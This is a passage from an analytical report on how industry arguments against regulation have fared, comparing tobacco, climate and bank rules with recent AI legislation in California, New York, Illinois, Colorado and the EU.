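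The next table applies the invented arguments from the start of this section to these real starting points. A proposal counts as defeated if it did not become law or, for the 98 issues, if policy did not change.

| Proposal | Chance of defeat at the start | After the common warning (95% and 90%) | After the less common argument (30% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill in Congress, 1999–2000 | 95% | 95% | 98% |
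| One of the 98 Washington issues | 59% | 60% | 81% |
| A European Commission proposal, 2008 | 7% | 7% | 18% |

Where a rule is proposed matters far more to the outcome than whether companies warn that it will stifle innovation. When lobbyists give this warning, American AI bills usually fail and European proposals usually pass, so neither result is much evidence of the warning's effect.

### Studies of framing itself

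Testing whether framing matters requires measuring frames consistently across many groups. Klüver and Mahoney (2015), in *Measuring interest group framing strategies in public policy debates*, did this with software that analysed the words in interest groups' position papers and official documents. They tried the method on two EU debates, one about the environment and one about transport, and checked whether officials had moved towards the positions of groups that used a given frame. Two debates are too few to show which frames generally work, and officials can also move towards a group's position for reasons other than its framing.

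For their 2019 article *Framing by the Flock*, the political scientists Junk and Rasmussen coded newspaper articles on 50 issues in Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. They recorded whether more than 600 companies, unions and other groups framed the issues in terms of matters such as safety, the economy or rights. A group's own framing made no significant difference to whether it got what it wanted, but the framing used by its whole camp did.

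Groups seemed more likely to succeed when their camp was united. In the study's model, a group's chance of success was 26% if its camp was the least consistent in the data and 65% if its camp was the most consistent. The chance was 63% if the camp's main frame came to dominate the debate and 41% if another frame did.

Going from 41% to 63% more than doubles a group's odds of success, so knowing that a frame has come to dominate a debate may be much more useful than knowing that someone has used it. But an observer may learn which frame dominates only late in the debate, and a frame can become dominant because its camp is already winning. Journalists may repeat the arguments of people they expect to win, and politicians often adopt the winners' language to explain their votes.

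If unity does help, the AI industry may be weakening its case by using so many arguments. An industry that moves between innovation, China and fifty different state laws could look inconsistent to a researcher coding its arguments. Ulucanlar and colleagues would see many of these arguments as versions of one story, the policy dystopia. Nobody has tested which of these descriptions matters to legislators.

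### Comments that agencies cite and ignore

Alexander Love compared the draft and final texts of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 to see what changed after the public commented. According to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from groups with plenty of money and staff. Love's explanation is that agencies want to show a court that they considered the objections, while still doing what they had planned.

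A citation is poor evidence of influence. Kinnard (2026) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission cited well-prepared comments from members of Congress more often than comments from the most powerful members. But the commission may have read the well-prepared comments carefully and still changed nothing.

Small requests succeed more often than large ones. In *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with a large economic impact, Shapiro found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when commenters asked only for clearer wording, and significantly less often when commenters asked for a different policy.

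Even when a rule changes after people object, the objections may not be the reason. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used AI to match comments with individual requirements in Environmental Protection Agency rules. The agency revised 69% of the requirements that at least five commenters had discussed and 51.5% of the others. Among requirements within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some rules probably attract many comments and also need a lot of rewriting. Most of the revisions were to requirements that nobody had commented on. The side people took also made no clear difference, as the agency revised 62% of the requirements that someone opposed and 68% of those that someone supported.

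### Why the cause is hard to find

Companies choose which bills to fight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they ignore bills with a 20% chance of passing and fight those with a 70% chance, and that their arguments lower that 70% to 60%. A researcher who only compared how often the two groups of bills passed would conclude that industry opposition triples a bill's chance of passing, when it actually lowers that chance by ten percentage points.

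Companies also choose what to argue. Car makers, for instance, asked for national emission standards only once states besides California were considering their own. If AI companies likewise complain about a patchwork of state laws mainly when states are already passing them, the complaint will appear alongside successful regulation even if it slows regulation down.

Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators a group lobbies. In a 2009 article, Daniel Bergan reported that an email campaign for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire made the targeted legislators more likely to support the bill. But Matthew Camp and colleagues later ran four experiments in two state legislatures and found no clear effect from lobbying. These experiments tested the effect of contacting legislators more than the content of any argument. Companies are also unlikely to choose at random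 whom to lobby about a law that could cost them billions.

Researchers can also miss proposals that never get far enough for anyone to argue against them. Around 2000, dozens of American civil rights groups were campaigning against racial bias in criminal justice. Their issue appeared in 37 news stories during one Congress, more than twice the median for the 98 issues, but Hojnacki and colleagues (2006) found that nobody introduced a major bill. Opponents didn't bother to organize. A researcher counting arguments in hearings would have found none, although the opponents of reform had won. Dür and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their work, which begins only once the Commission has proposed a law. Business may have blocked other proposals before that stage.

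Companies can also influence officials without saying anything. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position because private companies decide where to invest and whom to employ. Voters punish governments for unemployment, so officials have a reason to avoid upsetting investors even if no one lobbies them. Political scientists call this structural power. A governor who wants a new data centre may drop an AI bill before the data centre's developer complains. If the developer later warns about lost jobs, observers may credit the warning for a decision the governor had already made.

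Structural power has limits. Dür and colleagues quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who pointed out that American companies had faced rising taxes and more regulation over the years. Structural power should also be weaker where a company cannot escape a rule by investing elsewhere.

### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business is strongest on issues most voters ignore. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power.

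Culpepper argues that most politicians don't spend time learning about takeover law because it is complicated and wins few votes. They rely on managers for expertise and let them help draft proposals in small working groups. Journalists also rely on managers to explain the subject. If voters start paying more attention, politicians have a reason to study the issue and challenge the experts. Culpepper contrasts takeover law with executive pay, which makes voters angry. Managers found it harder to get their way on that issue.

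The finding that business does best when nobody opposes it fits this account. The European evidence is less clear. Dür and colleagues found that conflict between interest groups hurt business but the amount of newspaper coverage made no difference. However, they left out nearly all proposals that fewer than two of five major newspapers mentioned, so they had little chance to observe truly quiet politics.

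AI gets a lot of public attention, partly because its own developers have warned about it, but particular decisions can still be quiet. Few voters will follow a committee deciding how to measure a model's computing power or what an auditor must examine, and companies have most of the relevant expertise. Once executives are answering senators on television, the issue is no longer quiet, and business wins less reliably. If Culpepper is right, companies may defeat some rules without making any public argument, while the rules they publicly attack are the ones with enough support to pass. The ratio in Bayes' rule could then be below one, and hearing the industry argue against a rule in public would be slight evidence that the rule will be adopted.

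## How the arguments fared in tobacco, fossil fuels and finance

Tobacco, fossil fuel and finance companies made much the same arguments for decades, winning some fights over regulation and losing others. The arguments alone therefore cannot explain why the outcomes changed. Following each industry over time and comparing similar fights that ended differently makes it easier to see what else might explain the changes.

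### Cigarettes from the label to the settlement

The 1965 warning label was close to what cigarette makers wanted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the companies lobbied for a single line of text and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. The label later helped them in court, because they could tell a jury that the smoker had seen the warning.

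Smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims against tobacco companies between 1954 and 1994. Only two succeeded at trial, and appeals courts overturned both verdicts. Jurors tended to think that people who chose to smoke had accepted the risk.

In May 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies to recover what it had spent treating poor smokers. The companies could not argue that the state had chosen to smoke, and other states soon brought similar cases. Liggett, a small cigarette maker, broke with the others and settled with several states in 1996. A year later it admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. Minnesota's lawyers forced the companies to produce tens of millions of pages of internal documents, and the state's settlement in May 1998 opened them to the public.

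The next month the Senate debated a bill by John McCain, an Arizona Republican, that would have raised the price of a pack of cigarettes by $1.10 and given the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. The companies had accepted a national deal in 1997 that limited their liability in court, but they turned against McCain's bill as senators weakened that protection. They spent about $40 million on advertising that attacked the bill as a tax increase on working people, and they also warned of a black market. The bill needed 60 votes to proceed and got 57.

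Bommasani and colleagues report that the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 52 state and territory attorneys general in November, and that estimates of the payments over the first 25 years range from $200 billion to $240 billion. The companies also stopped using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, and closed the Tobacco Institute. They raised prices by about 45 cents a pack almost at once, so smokers paid much of the cost of the settlement.

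The companies defeated a bill in June and accepted a settlement in November. The same documents were public and many of the same lawsuits were pending both times. The settlement needed only the consent of the companies and the states, so 42 senators could not block it. The companies had good reason to consent, because losing to dozens of states in court might have ruined them. But the settlement did not include federal regulation, which came only in 2009, after Philip Morris decided to support it.

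### Louisiana, Ethiopia and New Zealand

Baton Rouge is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because its council voted twice on whether to ban indoor smoking. In April 2016 the city's three casinos warned that a ban would reduce jobs, tips and tax revenue, and the measure failed on a six-to-six vote. In 2017 opponents made largely the same case, but the council passed the ban.

*Securing Smokefree Laws Covering Casinos and Bars in Louisiana* (Wakefield and Glantz, 2022) credits the smoking ban's passage to years of advertising, local organizing and a broad coalition of health groups. Elections in late 2016 had also changed the council's membership. By June 2017, seven of its twelve members were sponsoring the ban, so opponents had probably lost before the final hearing in August.

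New Orleans passed its smoking ban unanimously in January 2015, although Harrah's casino and its allies predicted losses for business, tourism and the city budget. The American Public Health Association, whose annual meeting had just brought about 12,000 people to the city, had said it would not return unless New Orleans passed a ban. Concern for tourism was therefore a reason to vote for the ban as well as against it.

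After losing the fight over the smoking ban, Harrah's joined 54 other businesses in a lawsuit, which a court dismissed. It also tried to change its state contract, which required it to employ at least 2,455 people. Harrah's had wanted to lower that minimum since 2007 and now cited the smoking ban as the reason. It backed a state bill that would have let it renegotiate, but a committee rejected the bill.

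Louisiana's other victories are weaker evidence of how to beat a determined industry, because only three of the 30 places with such laws by 2021 had a casino operating when they voted. Wakefield and Glantz also interviewed only people from health organizations, who may overrate their own campaigning.

Ethiopia's parliament passed a strict tobacco law in 2019 and a new tobacco tax in 2020. *Framing, moral foundations and health taxes* (Erku, Yigzaw and colleagues, 2023) examines the debate. The country's main cigarette maker said it paid the government over 1.2 billion birr and that smugglers already supplied 44% of the market. Business groups defended adults' freedom to smoke. The finance ministry at first cited the smuggling figure as a reason to keep the tax low. Health officials and campaigners replied that smuggling depended more on border control than on tax, and that a tax of eight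 birr a pack would raise more money than the five birr first proposed. The final law set the tax at eight birr a pack plus 30% of production cost.

Erku and colleagues give much of the credit for the 2019 law to how the health side framed the issue, but health groups had been pressing for change since 2014 without much success. A new prime minister who wanted more tax revenue took office in 2018, and the health side's proposal offered some. The unanimous vote for the law is also weak evidence of persuasion, because the ruling coalition and its allies held every seat in parliament.

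New Zealand went further than either with a 2022 law that would have removed nearly all the nicotine from cigarettes, cut the number of shops selling tobacco from about 6,000 to 600, and banned sales to anyone born after 2008. Voters elected a new government in October 2023, and it repealed all three measures in February 2024.

In *Looking back and planning ahead*, Hoek, Waa and colleagues (2025) compare ministers' statements with what tobacco companies had told parliament. The ministers and the companies both called the law prohibition and predicted a black market and more crime. Hoek and colleagues acknowledge that these similarities do not prove the companies persuaded anyone. Removing nicotine was popular even with people who had voted for the new government, and the health minister, Shane Reti, had supported it while in opposition.

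The smuggling argument was weak but not baseless. Even an industry-funded report estimated that New Zealanders' use of illicit tobacco fell by about 27% between 2019 and 2022. But no country had tried removing nicotine, so past figures could not show what would happen. South Africa banned all tobacco sales for five months during the Covid-19 pandemic, and researchers there think the ban increased smuggling. New Zealand was not planning a total ban, so smuggling might have increased less there.

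Money may explain New Zealand's repeal of the law better than the arguments about crime do. The country's new finance minister, Nicola Willis, said the tobacco tax revenue kept by the repeal would help pay for tax cuts. Ethiopia's treasury, by contrast, gained from its health measure.

### Climate law from 2009 to 2026

In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions, 219 to 212. It used cap and trade, the system of tradable permits that Congress had adopted for acid rain. Opponents said the bill would destroy jobs, send factories to China and raise household bills. House Republicans put the cost at about $3,100 a year for each household, citing a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. John Reilly, one of the economists behind the study, said they had misused it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the cost in 2020 would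 be $175 for each household.

The Senate never voted on the bill, and its leaders gave up in July 2010, even though Democrats controlled both houses and had held 60 Senate seats for several months. Industry had also split, with General Electric, Duke Energy and BP among the companies that joined environmental groups in an alliance calling for a cap. But unemployment was near 10%, Democrats from coal and manufacturing states were reluctant, and BP and two other companies had left the alliance in February 2010.

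A major oil spill while the Senate bill was pending didn't help it either. In April 2010 an explosion on a BP drilling rig killed 11 people and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. The bill's sponsors had planned to win votes by allowing more offshore drilling, and the spill made that bargain much harder to offer.

The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 that lobbying by companies on both sides had reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. They inferred this from how companies' share prices moved with the bill's prospects and how much each company spent on lobbying. If they are right, lobbying mattered a good deal, but their method cannot separate the effect of lobbyists' arguments from that of access, donations or anything else the money bought.

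That October Joe Manchin, a Democrat running for the Senate in West Virginia, fired a rifle at a copy of the bill in a campaign advertisement. Twelve years later he cast a decisive vote for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history. The law offered about $370 billion for clean energy and climate, mostly as tax credits, and required the government to keep offering land and sea for oil and gas drilling. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority.

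Democrats had a smaller majority in 2022 than in 2010, but they chose a different kind of policy. A cap raises the price of coal power, so warnings about household bills apply to it directly. Taxpayers fund a subsidy instead, and it gives some companies a reason to support the law.

Republicans won control of Congress and the White House in 2024 and cut many of the subsidies in July 2025, again by 51 votes to 50 in the Senate. Buyers of electric cars lost their tax credit that September. Wind and solar projects that had not begun construction by July 4, 2026, must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. Congress kept the credit for carbon capture, which oil companies wanted. It cut most of the others even though clean energy investment had gone largely to Republican districts and 21 House Republicans had signed a letter defending the credits. Democrats won the House in November 2026, but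 President Trump can veto any bill to restore them.

### Bank rules after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 reversed much of the derivatives exemption of 2000, created a consumer protection bureau and tightened oversight of any bank with more than $50 billion in assets. Banks predicted, as they had before, that the law would reduce credit and slow growth. But millions of Americans had lost their homes or jobs, the government had just rescued the largest banks, and Democrats controlled Congress. The law passed the Senate 60 to 39, with only three Republican votes.

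By 2018 Republicans held both houses and the economy was growing. Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, although regulators could still apply such rules to banks with over $100 billion. Supporters talked mostly about small community banks, and the law did loosen several rules for them, but the new threshold helped much larger banks. Partisan control only partly explains the change, since 17 senators from the Democratic side also voted for it.

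Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 for a higher threshold, was among the banks that benefited from the looser rules. It failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. In its review that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, then its own supervisors, and said that the looser rules had contributed.

In July 2023 regulators proposed to make large banks hold more capital under Basel III. Banks ran television advertisements warning that mortgages and small business loans would cost more. Some housing and civil rights groups also worried about mortgages, particularly for buyers with small deposits. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision offered to halve the increase, but regulators had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office.

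New officials then proposed a cut instead. According to Roland (2026), in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*, the 2023 plan would have raised requirements by 19%, while the March 2026 plan would lower them by a net 4.8%. The comparison is rough, because the newer figure also counts changes to stress tests (exercises that estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession) and to a surcharge on the largest banks.

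At the meeting to consider the new plan, one official noted that "it has been almost two decades since the crisis" (Federal Reserve, *Open Board Meeting Transcript*, 2026). The banks' warning about credit had become part of the official case for the rule. *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026), in the American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal, describes the plan as part of an effort to increase lending. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, said that capital would still be substantially higher than before the crisis, so banks have won back only part of what they lost after 2008.

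The cut was not yet final on December 1, 2026, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

### What changed when the outcome did

Each of the usual explanations fits at least one of these cases and fails in another.

| Possible cause | Present when regulation advanced | Present when it failed or lost ground |
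|---|---|---|
| A crisis | Dodd-Frank, 2010 | The bank capital increase proposed in 2023 |
| Disclosed documents | The tobacco settlement, 1998 | McCain's tobacco bill, 1998 |
| Litigation | The tobacco settlement, 1998 | McCain's tobacco bill, 1998 |
| A split within the industry | The federal tobacco law of 2009 | Cap and trade, 2010 |
| Control by the party that favours regulation | The climate subsidies of 2022 | Cap and trade, 2010 |
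| Public salience | The second vote in Baton Rouge, 2017 | New Zealand's repeal, 2024 |

The size of a crisis and the time since it happened both seem to affect how well arguments against regulation work. The crash of 2008 put millions of people out of work, and Congress tightened financial regulation within two years. When banks failed in 2023, the government protected depositors, no recession followed, and most people soon stopped thinking about bank capital.

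Company documents seem to have mattered most when someone could use them in court. Exxon's climate research has been public since 2015, but Congress still cut the climate subsidies ten years later. Cigarette makers' papers were dangerous to them because juries could award damages regardless of how senators voted.

A split within an industry helps regulation pass only if the companies that break away keep supporting a specific bill. Philip Morris did so for most of a decade, but BP left the climate alliance when the Senate bill was in trouble. In South Africa, international cigarette companies and small local ones accuse each other of smuggling, but parliament still has not passed the government's tobacco bill.

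The fight over bank capital fits poorly with Culpepper's theory that business does best when few people are watching. Bank capital is a very obscure political issue, yet banks bought advertising to draw attention to it and regulators retreated. Perhaps the banks drew attention only to the side of the issue that helped them, by getting people to think about mortgages rather than bank failures.

A change in who held office is the factor these cases most often share. It preceded the second vote in Baton Rouge, Ethiopia's tobacco law, New Zealand's repeal, both turns in American climate policy and all three in bank regulation. But this is a small set of famous cases, and the causes overlap. For example, the 2008 crisis helped Democrats win the election that gave them the votes for Dodd-Frank. The tobacco settlement also didn't require new leadership, since it largely bypassed Congress.

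### Delay as a victory

Counting only whether a rule passed understates how well an industry did. If a rule would cost an industry $300 million a year, delaying it for five years would save $1.5 billion, even if legislators then adopted it unchanged. Companies that expect to lose can therefore still have good reason to spend heavily on fighting a rule.

South Africa's health department published a tobacco bill in 2018 that would require smoke-free indoor public places and plain packs, and regulate e-cigarettes. The bill reached parliament in 2022, but parliament still had not adopted it in January 2025, according to *Unpacking complexities surrounding tobacco control policy formulation and tobacco industry interference* (Zatoński, Bertscher and colleagues, 2025). Companies had lobbied officials, tried to influence the study of the bill's effects and steered discussion towards smuggling and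 tax, which other departments handle. Corruption and the pandemic also slowed the government, so the companies probably caused only part of the delay.

A long delay before a law takes effect gives opponents another chance to defeat it. New Zealand's cut in the number of tobacco shops was due in July 2024 and its nicotine limit in April 2025, so the new government could repeal both before anyone had seen whether they worked. New Orleans gave its bars and casinos three months to prepare for its smoking ban. By that June, a study had found that indoor air had improved from unhealthy to safe levels, so anyone who wanted to repeal the ban would have had to argue against that evidence.

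An industry can also gain after a law takes effect if officials do nothing. Ethiopia's finance ministry had permission to raise the tobacco tax by 10% a year but left it unchanged in 2021, while inflation reduced the real value of the eight-birr tax on each pack. Erku and colleagues suspect that the ministry left the tax unchanged because of the smuggling argument, though they could not confirm it.

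### What California's experts took from this history

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley for advice on how to govern AI. The report they led, published in June 2025, takes no position on any particular bill. It uses tobacco and energy as case studies of what goes wrong when companies know more about a danger than the public does.

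Bommasani and colleagues conclude from tobacco that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, because cigarette makers hid their own research and drowned out other people's. They take from energy the lesson that outsiders should check these disclosures. They call the combination "trust but verify".

The paper says it is not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies, and notes that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. It also describes regulation that worked without crippling an industry, including seat belt laws, building codes and pesticide rules. It acknowledges that AI differs from some of these cases, because a person can decide to wear a seat belt but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

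They recommend that developers tell the public more about where they get training data, how they handle safety and security, how they test models before release and what happens afterwards. In a 2024 index they cite, major developers scored an average of 34% for openness about training data, 31% about measures to reduce risk and 15% about their models' effects on society. They say some information should go only to a government agency or a trusted auditor, since publishing it could help thieves or competitors. They also want protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm.

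One argument for disclosure is that it can benefit companies too, since a developer with good safety practices would face less risk from lawsuits. The tobacco record only partly supports this. Cigarette makers might have avoided the later charge of deceit by disclosing the risks of smoking in the 1950s, but they would also have lost customers. A company with a dangerous product can still do better by staying silent, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

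Bommasani and colleagues call transparency necessary but insufficient. The histories show that it is insufficient more clearly than they show that it is necessary. Congress already had the Surgeon General's report when it chose the weak cigarette label in 1965, so missing evidence was not the main obstacle. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that outside assessment of oil companies' climate research could have led to better policy. It might have helped in the early 1980s, and it would have made the companies' later expressions of doubt harder to defend. But by 1988 Congress had similar forecasts from independent scientists.

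## How the arguments have fared in AI legislation since 2023

Governor Newsom's decisions on two bills by state senator Scott Wiener are AI's closest parallel to the two votes on smoking in Baton Rouge. Both bills concerned the safety of advanced models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Opponents said both bills would slow innovation, burden small companies and interfere in what should be federal policy.

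Legislators elsewhere heard similar warnings and also reached different results. The table covers seven of the best-known proposals, which are not a random sample. The last column uses the six outcomes introduced earlier.

| Proposal | Main arguments against it | Opponents and supporters | Removed or softened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Innovation, competitiveness, cost, firms leaving | Against parts of it: OpenAI, Mistral, many European manufacturers. For: consumer and civil rights groups | Automatic high-risk status for every listed use; a duty on most private companies to assess effects on people's rights | Adopted in 2024; high-risk duties delayed in 2026 |
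| California SB 1047 | Innovation, thin evidence, firms leaving, need for a federal rule | Against: OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z. For: Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, safety groups | A new state agency; most lawsuits before any harm occurs | Defeated in 2024 |
| Colorado's AI law | Innovation, cost to small firms, patchwork | Against: technology trade groups, later xAI. For: consumer and civil rights groups | In 2026: the duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments | Adopted in 2024, delayed, then overturned and replaced with a milder law |
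| California SB 53 | Innovation, cost, patchwork | Against: Consumer Technology Association, Chamber of Progress. For: Anthropic, safety groups | Outside audits | Adopted in 2025, slightly weakened |
| California AB 1018 | AI race, innovation, cost to services | Against: California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, insurers. For: TechEquity | | Delayed in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Innovation, cost, patchwork | Against: a16z, trade groups. For: safety groups | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk; most of the fines | Weakened in 2025 |
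| Illinois SB 315 | Cost to start-ups, patchwork, vague audits | Against: American Innovators Network; TechNet objected to the audits. For: OpenAI, Anthropic | Main duties start in 2028, not 2027 | Adopted in 2026 |

### One governor, two bills

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that their largest models did not cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state.

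| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Who had the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million |
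| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead |
| Anthropic | Said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| Expert report | Newsom commissioned one after the veto | The experts reported three months before he signed |

In his veto message, Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection had little to do with industry's usual arguments. He also warned against restricting "the very innovation that fuels advancement". SB 53, which he signed, also covers only the largest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so his main objection applies equally to it.

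The two bills differed much more in what they would have cost a developer when something went wrong. SB 53 limited the fine for a violation to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation could have reached $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computation to train, and $100 million for a model that took $1 billion. A company shown to have failed to take reasonable care could also have lost far more in a lawsuit.

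At least five things changed between the bills: liability, scope, cost, the developers' positions and the expert report. Two bills are too few to establish which change mattered most, but later laws show that some were not necessary for a bill to pass. New York passed its law without commissioning a report like California's. Illinois included the audits that Wiener had dropped, and few legislators voted against them.

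Liability is harder to rule out. None of the three state laws on advanced models makes developers generally responsible for preventing harm. Colorado removed such a duty from its law in 2026, and the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 after it failed to win agreement. OpenAI's record in Illinois offers similar but less clear evidence. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that the company backed an earlier bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability for catastrophes. Chris Lehane of OpenAI later called the company's blanket support for that bill an oversight and said it had never supported the shield.

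The expert report may have helped SB 53 by making it harder to attack the bill for resting on thin evidence, since Bommasani and colleagues had recommended the kind of disclosure it required. But Newsom may have preferred a milder bill all along, and the report gave him a reason to sign one.

### How New York and Illinois followed California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than California's SB 53, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

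Illinois used the same template. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states define a catastrophe in nearly identical terms, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. All three also let a company comply by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state recognizes one. Illinois will accept such a standard only if it includes audits at least as strict as its own.

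The argument about a patchwork of state laws worked differently in Illinois than it had in Washington, becoming a reason to pass another state law as long as it matched the others. OpenAI told Illinois senators that the bill would help create a national standard, and legislators took up the idea "at the urging of industry lobbyists", according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026). Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of smaller AI companies, used the same premise against the bill, saying the audits broke an understanding that the three states would follow one framework.

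Kudon also called the audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. The audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they would affect very few such start-ups. He answered that AI companies grow quickly and that $500 million "is actually not that much money". He had a better point about small companies that build on large open models, since they might have to work out whether the law's definition of a frontier model covered them.

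The Illinois Senate approved the bill by 52 votes to 5, and nobody in the House voted against it. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it throughout. TechNet, a trade association, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI belongs to TechNet, so a company can support a bill under its own name while its association criticizes part of it.

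Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). He said Congress had not passed a similar law because many of its members were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Two of the most powerful companies with an interest in the bill had supported it. They had reason to, since leading developers already published safety frameworks and so had done much of the work, and amendments made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania warned Schweikert that such modest rules could "get locked in as the long-term norm".

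### Why broader laws did worse

California's AB 1018 and Colorado's law concern software that helps decide who gets a job, a flat or a loan. AB 1018 would have required developers to test such systems for discrimination and companies to disclose their use of them. *The United States*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, describes how opponents stopped the bill in 2025. The California Chamber of Commerce ran advertisements asking officials to "Keep California leading the AI race", and the bill's author paused the vote.

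Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which supported AB 1018, said that about a hundred lobbyists were working in the Capitol in the last days of the session, half of them only to kill this bill. Hers is a rough count by someone on the losing side, but SOMO also lists the industries that joined the technology companies in opposing it, including insurance, advertising and finance. A law on automated decisions affects all of these industries, and many of their lobbyists had been visiting state legislators for decades. A law on frontier models, by contrast, covers a handful of developers, some of whom want it.

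Colorado's 2024 AI law was due to take effect in February 2026. In 2025 legislators tried twice to rewrite it but agreed only on a delay to June 30, 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The next spring they agreed on a replacement, which senators introduced on May 1 and passed in its final version on May 12 by 34 votes to 1 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

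*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, lists what legislators removed from the law. Companies no longer have a duty of care to avoid discrimination, and they no longer have to run risk programmes, assess the effects of their systems or report to the attorney general. They must still tell people when software has influenced an important decision. People who lose out can correct wrong information and ask for a human to reconsider. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action.

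Opponents of Colorado's 2024 AI law made the same arguments in 2025, when an attempt to rewrite it failed, and in 2026, when another succeeded. By the second attempt, the law was about to take effect, and a federal court had blocked its enforcement four days before the new bill appeared (Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Robert Rodriguez, the sponsor who wrote both laws, had also changed his mind. He said of the earlier one, "It was pretty aggressive" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)).

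### Europe adopts a law and postpones it

In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies such as Siemens and Renault, argued in an open letter that the draft AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. That November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Legislators kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for the most powerful models. The European Parliament passed the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

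Companies kept making the argument after they had lost. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be "no stop the clock". In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties anyway, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the postponement became law in July 2026.

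The companies made much the same case in 2025 as in 2023, but circumstances had changed. The technical standards for compliance were late, which made the original deadlines hard to defend. European voters had elected a more right-wing Parliament in June 2024. That September, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published an influential report blaming regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology.

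The United States also applied pressure. SOMO recounts that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the EU would have to drop its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. Unlike an argument, this kind of threat can work on officials who think the rule is good. But his demand concerned digital rules in general, and it is hard to tell how much it contributed to the delay of this one.

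Legislators also tightened the law in the same amendment by banning apps that make fake nude images of people. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, a year before the earliest of the postponed duties.

### What the arguments would have predicted

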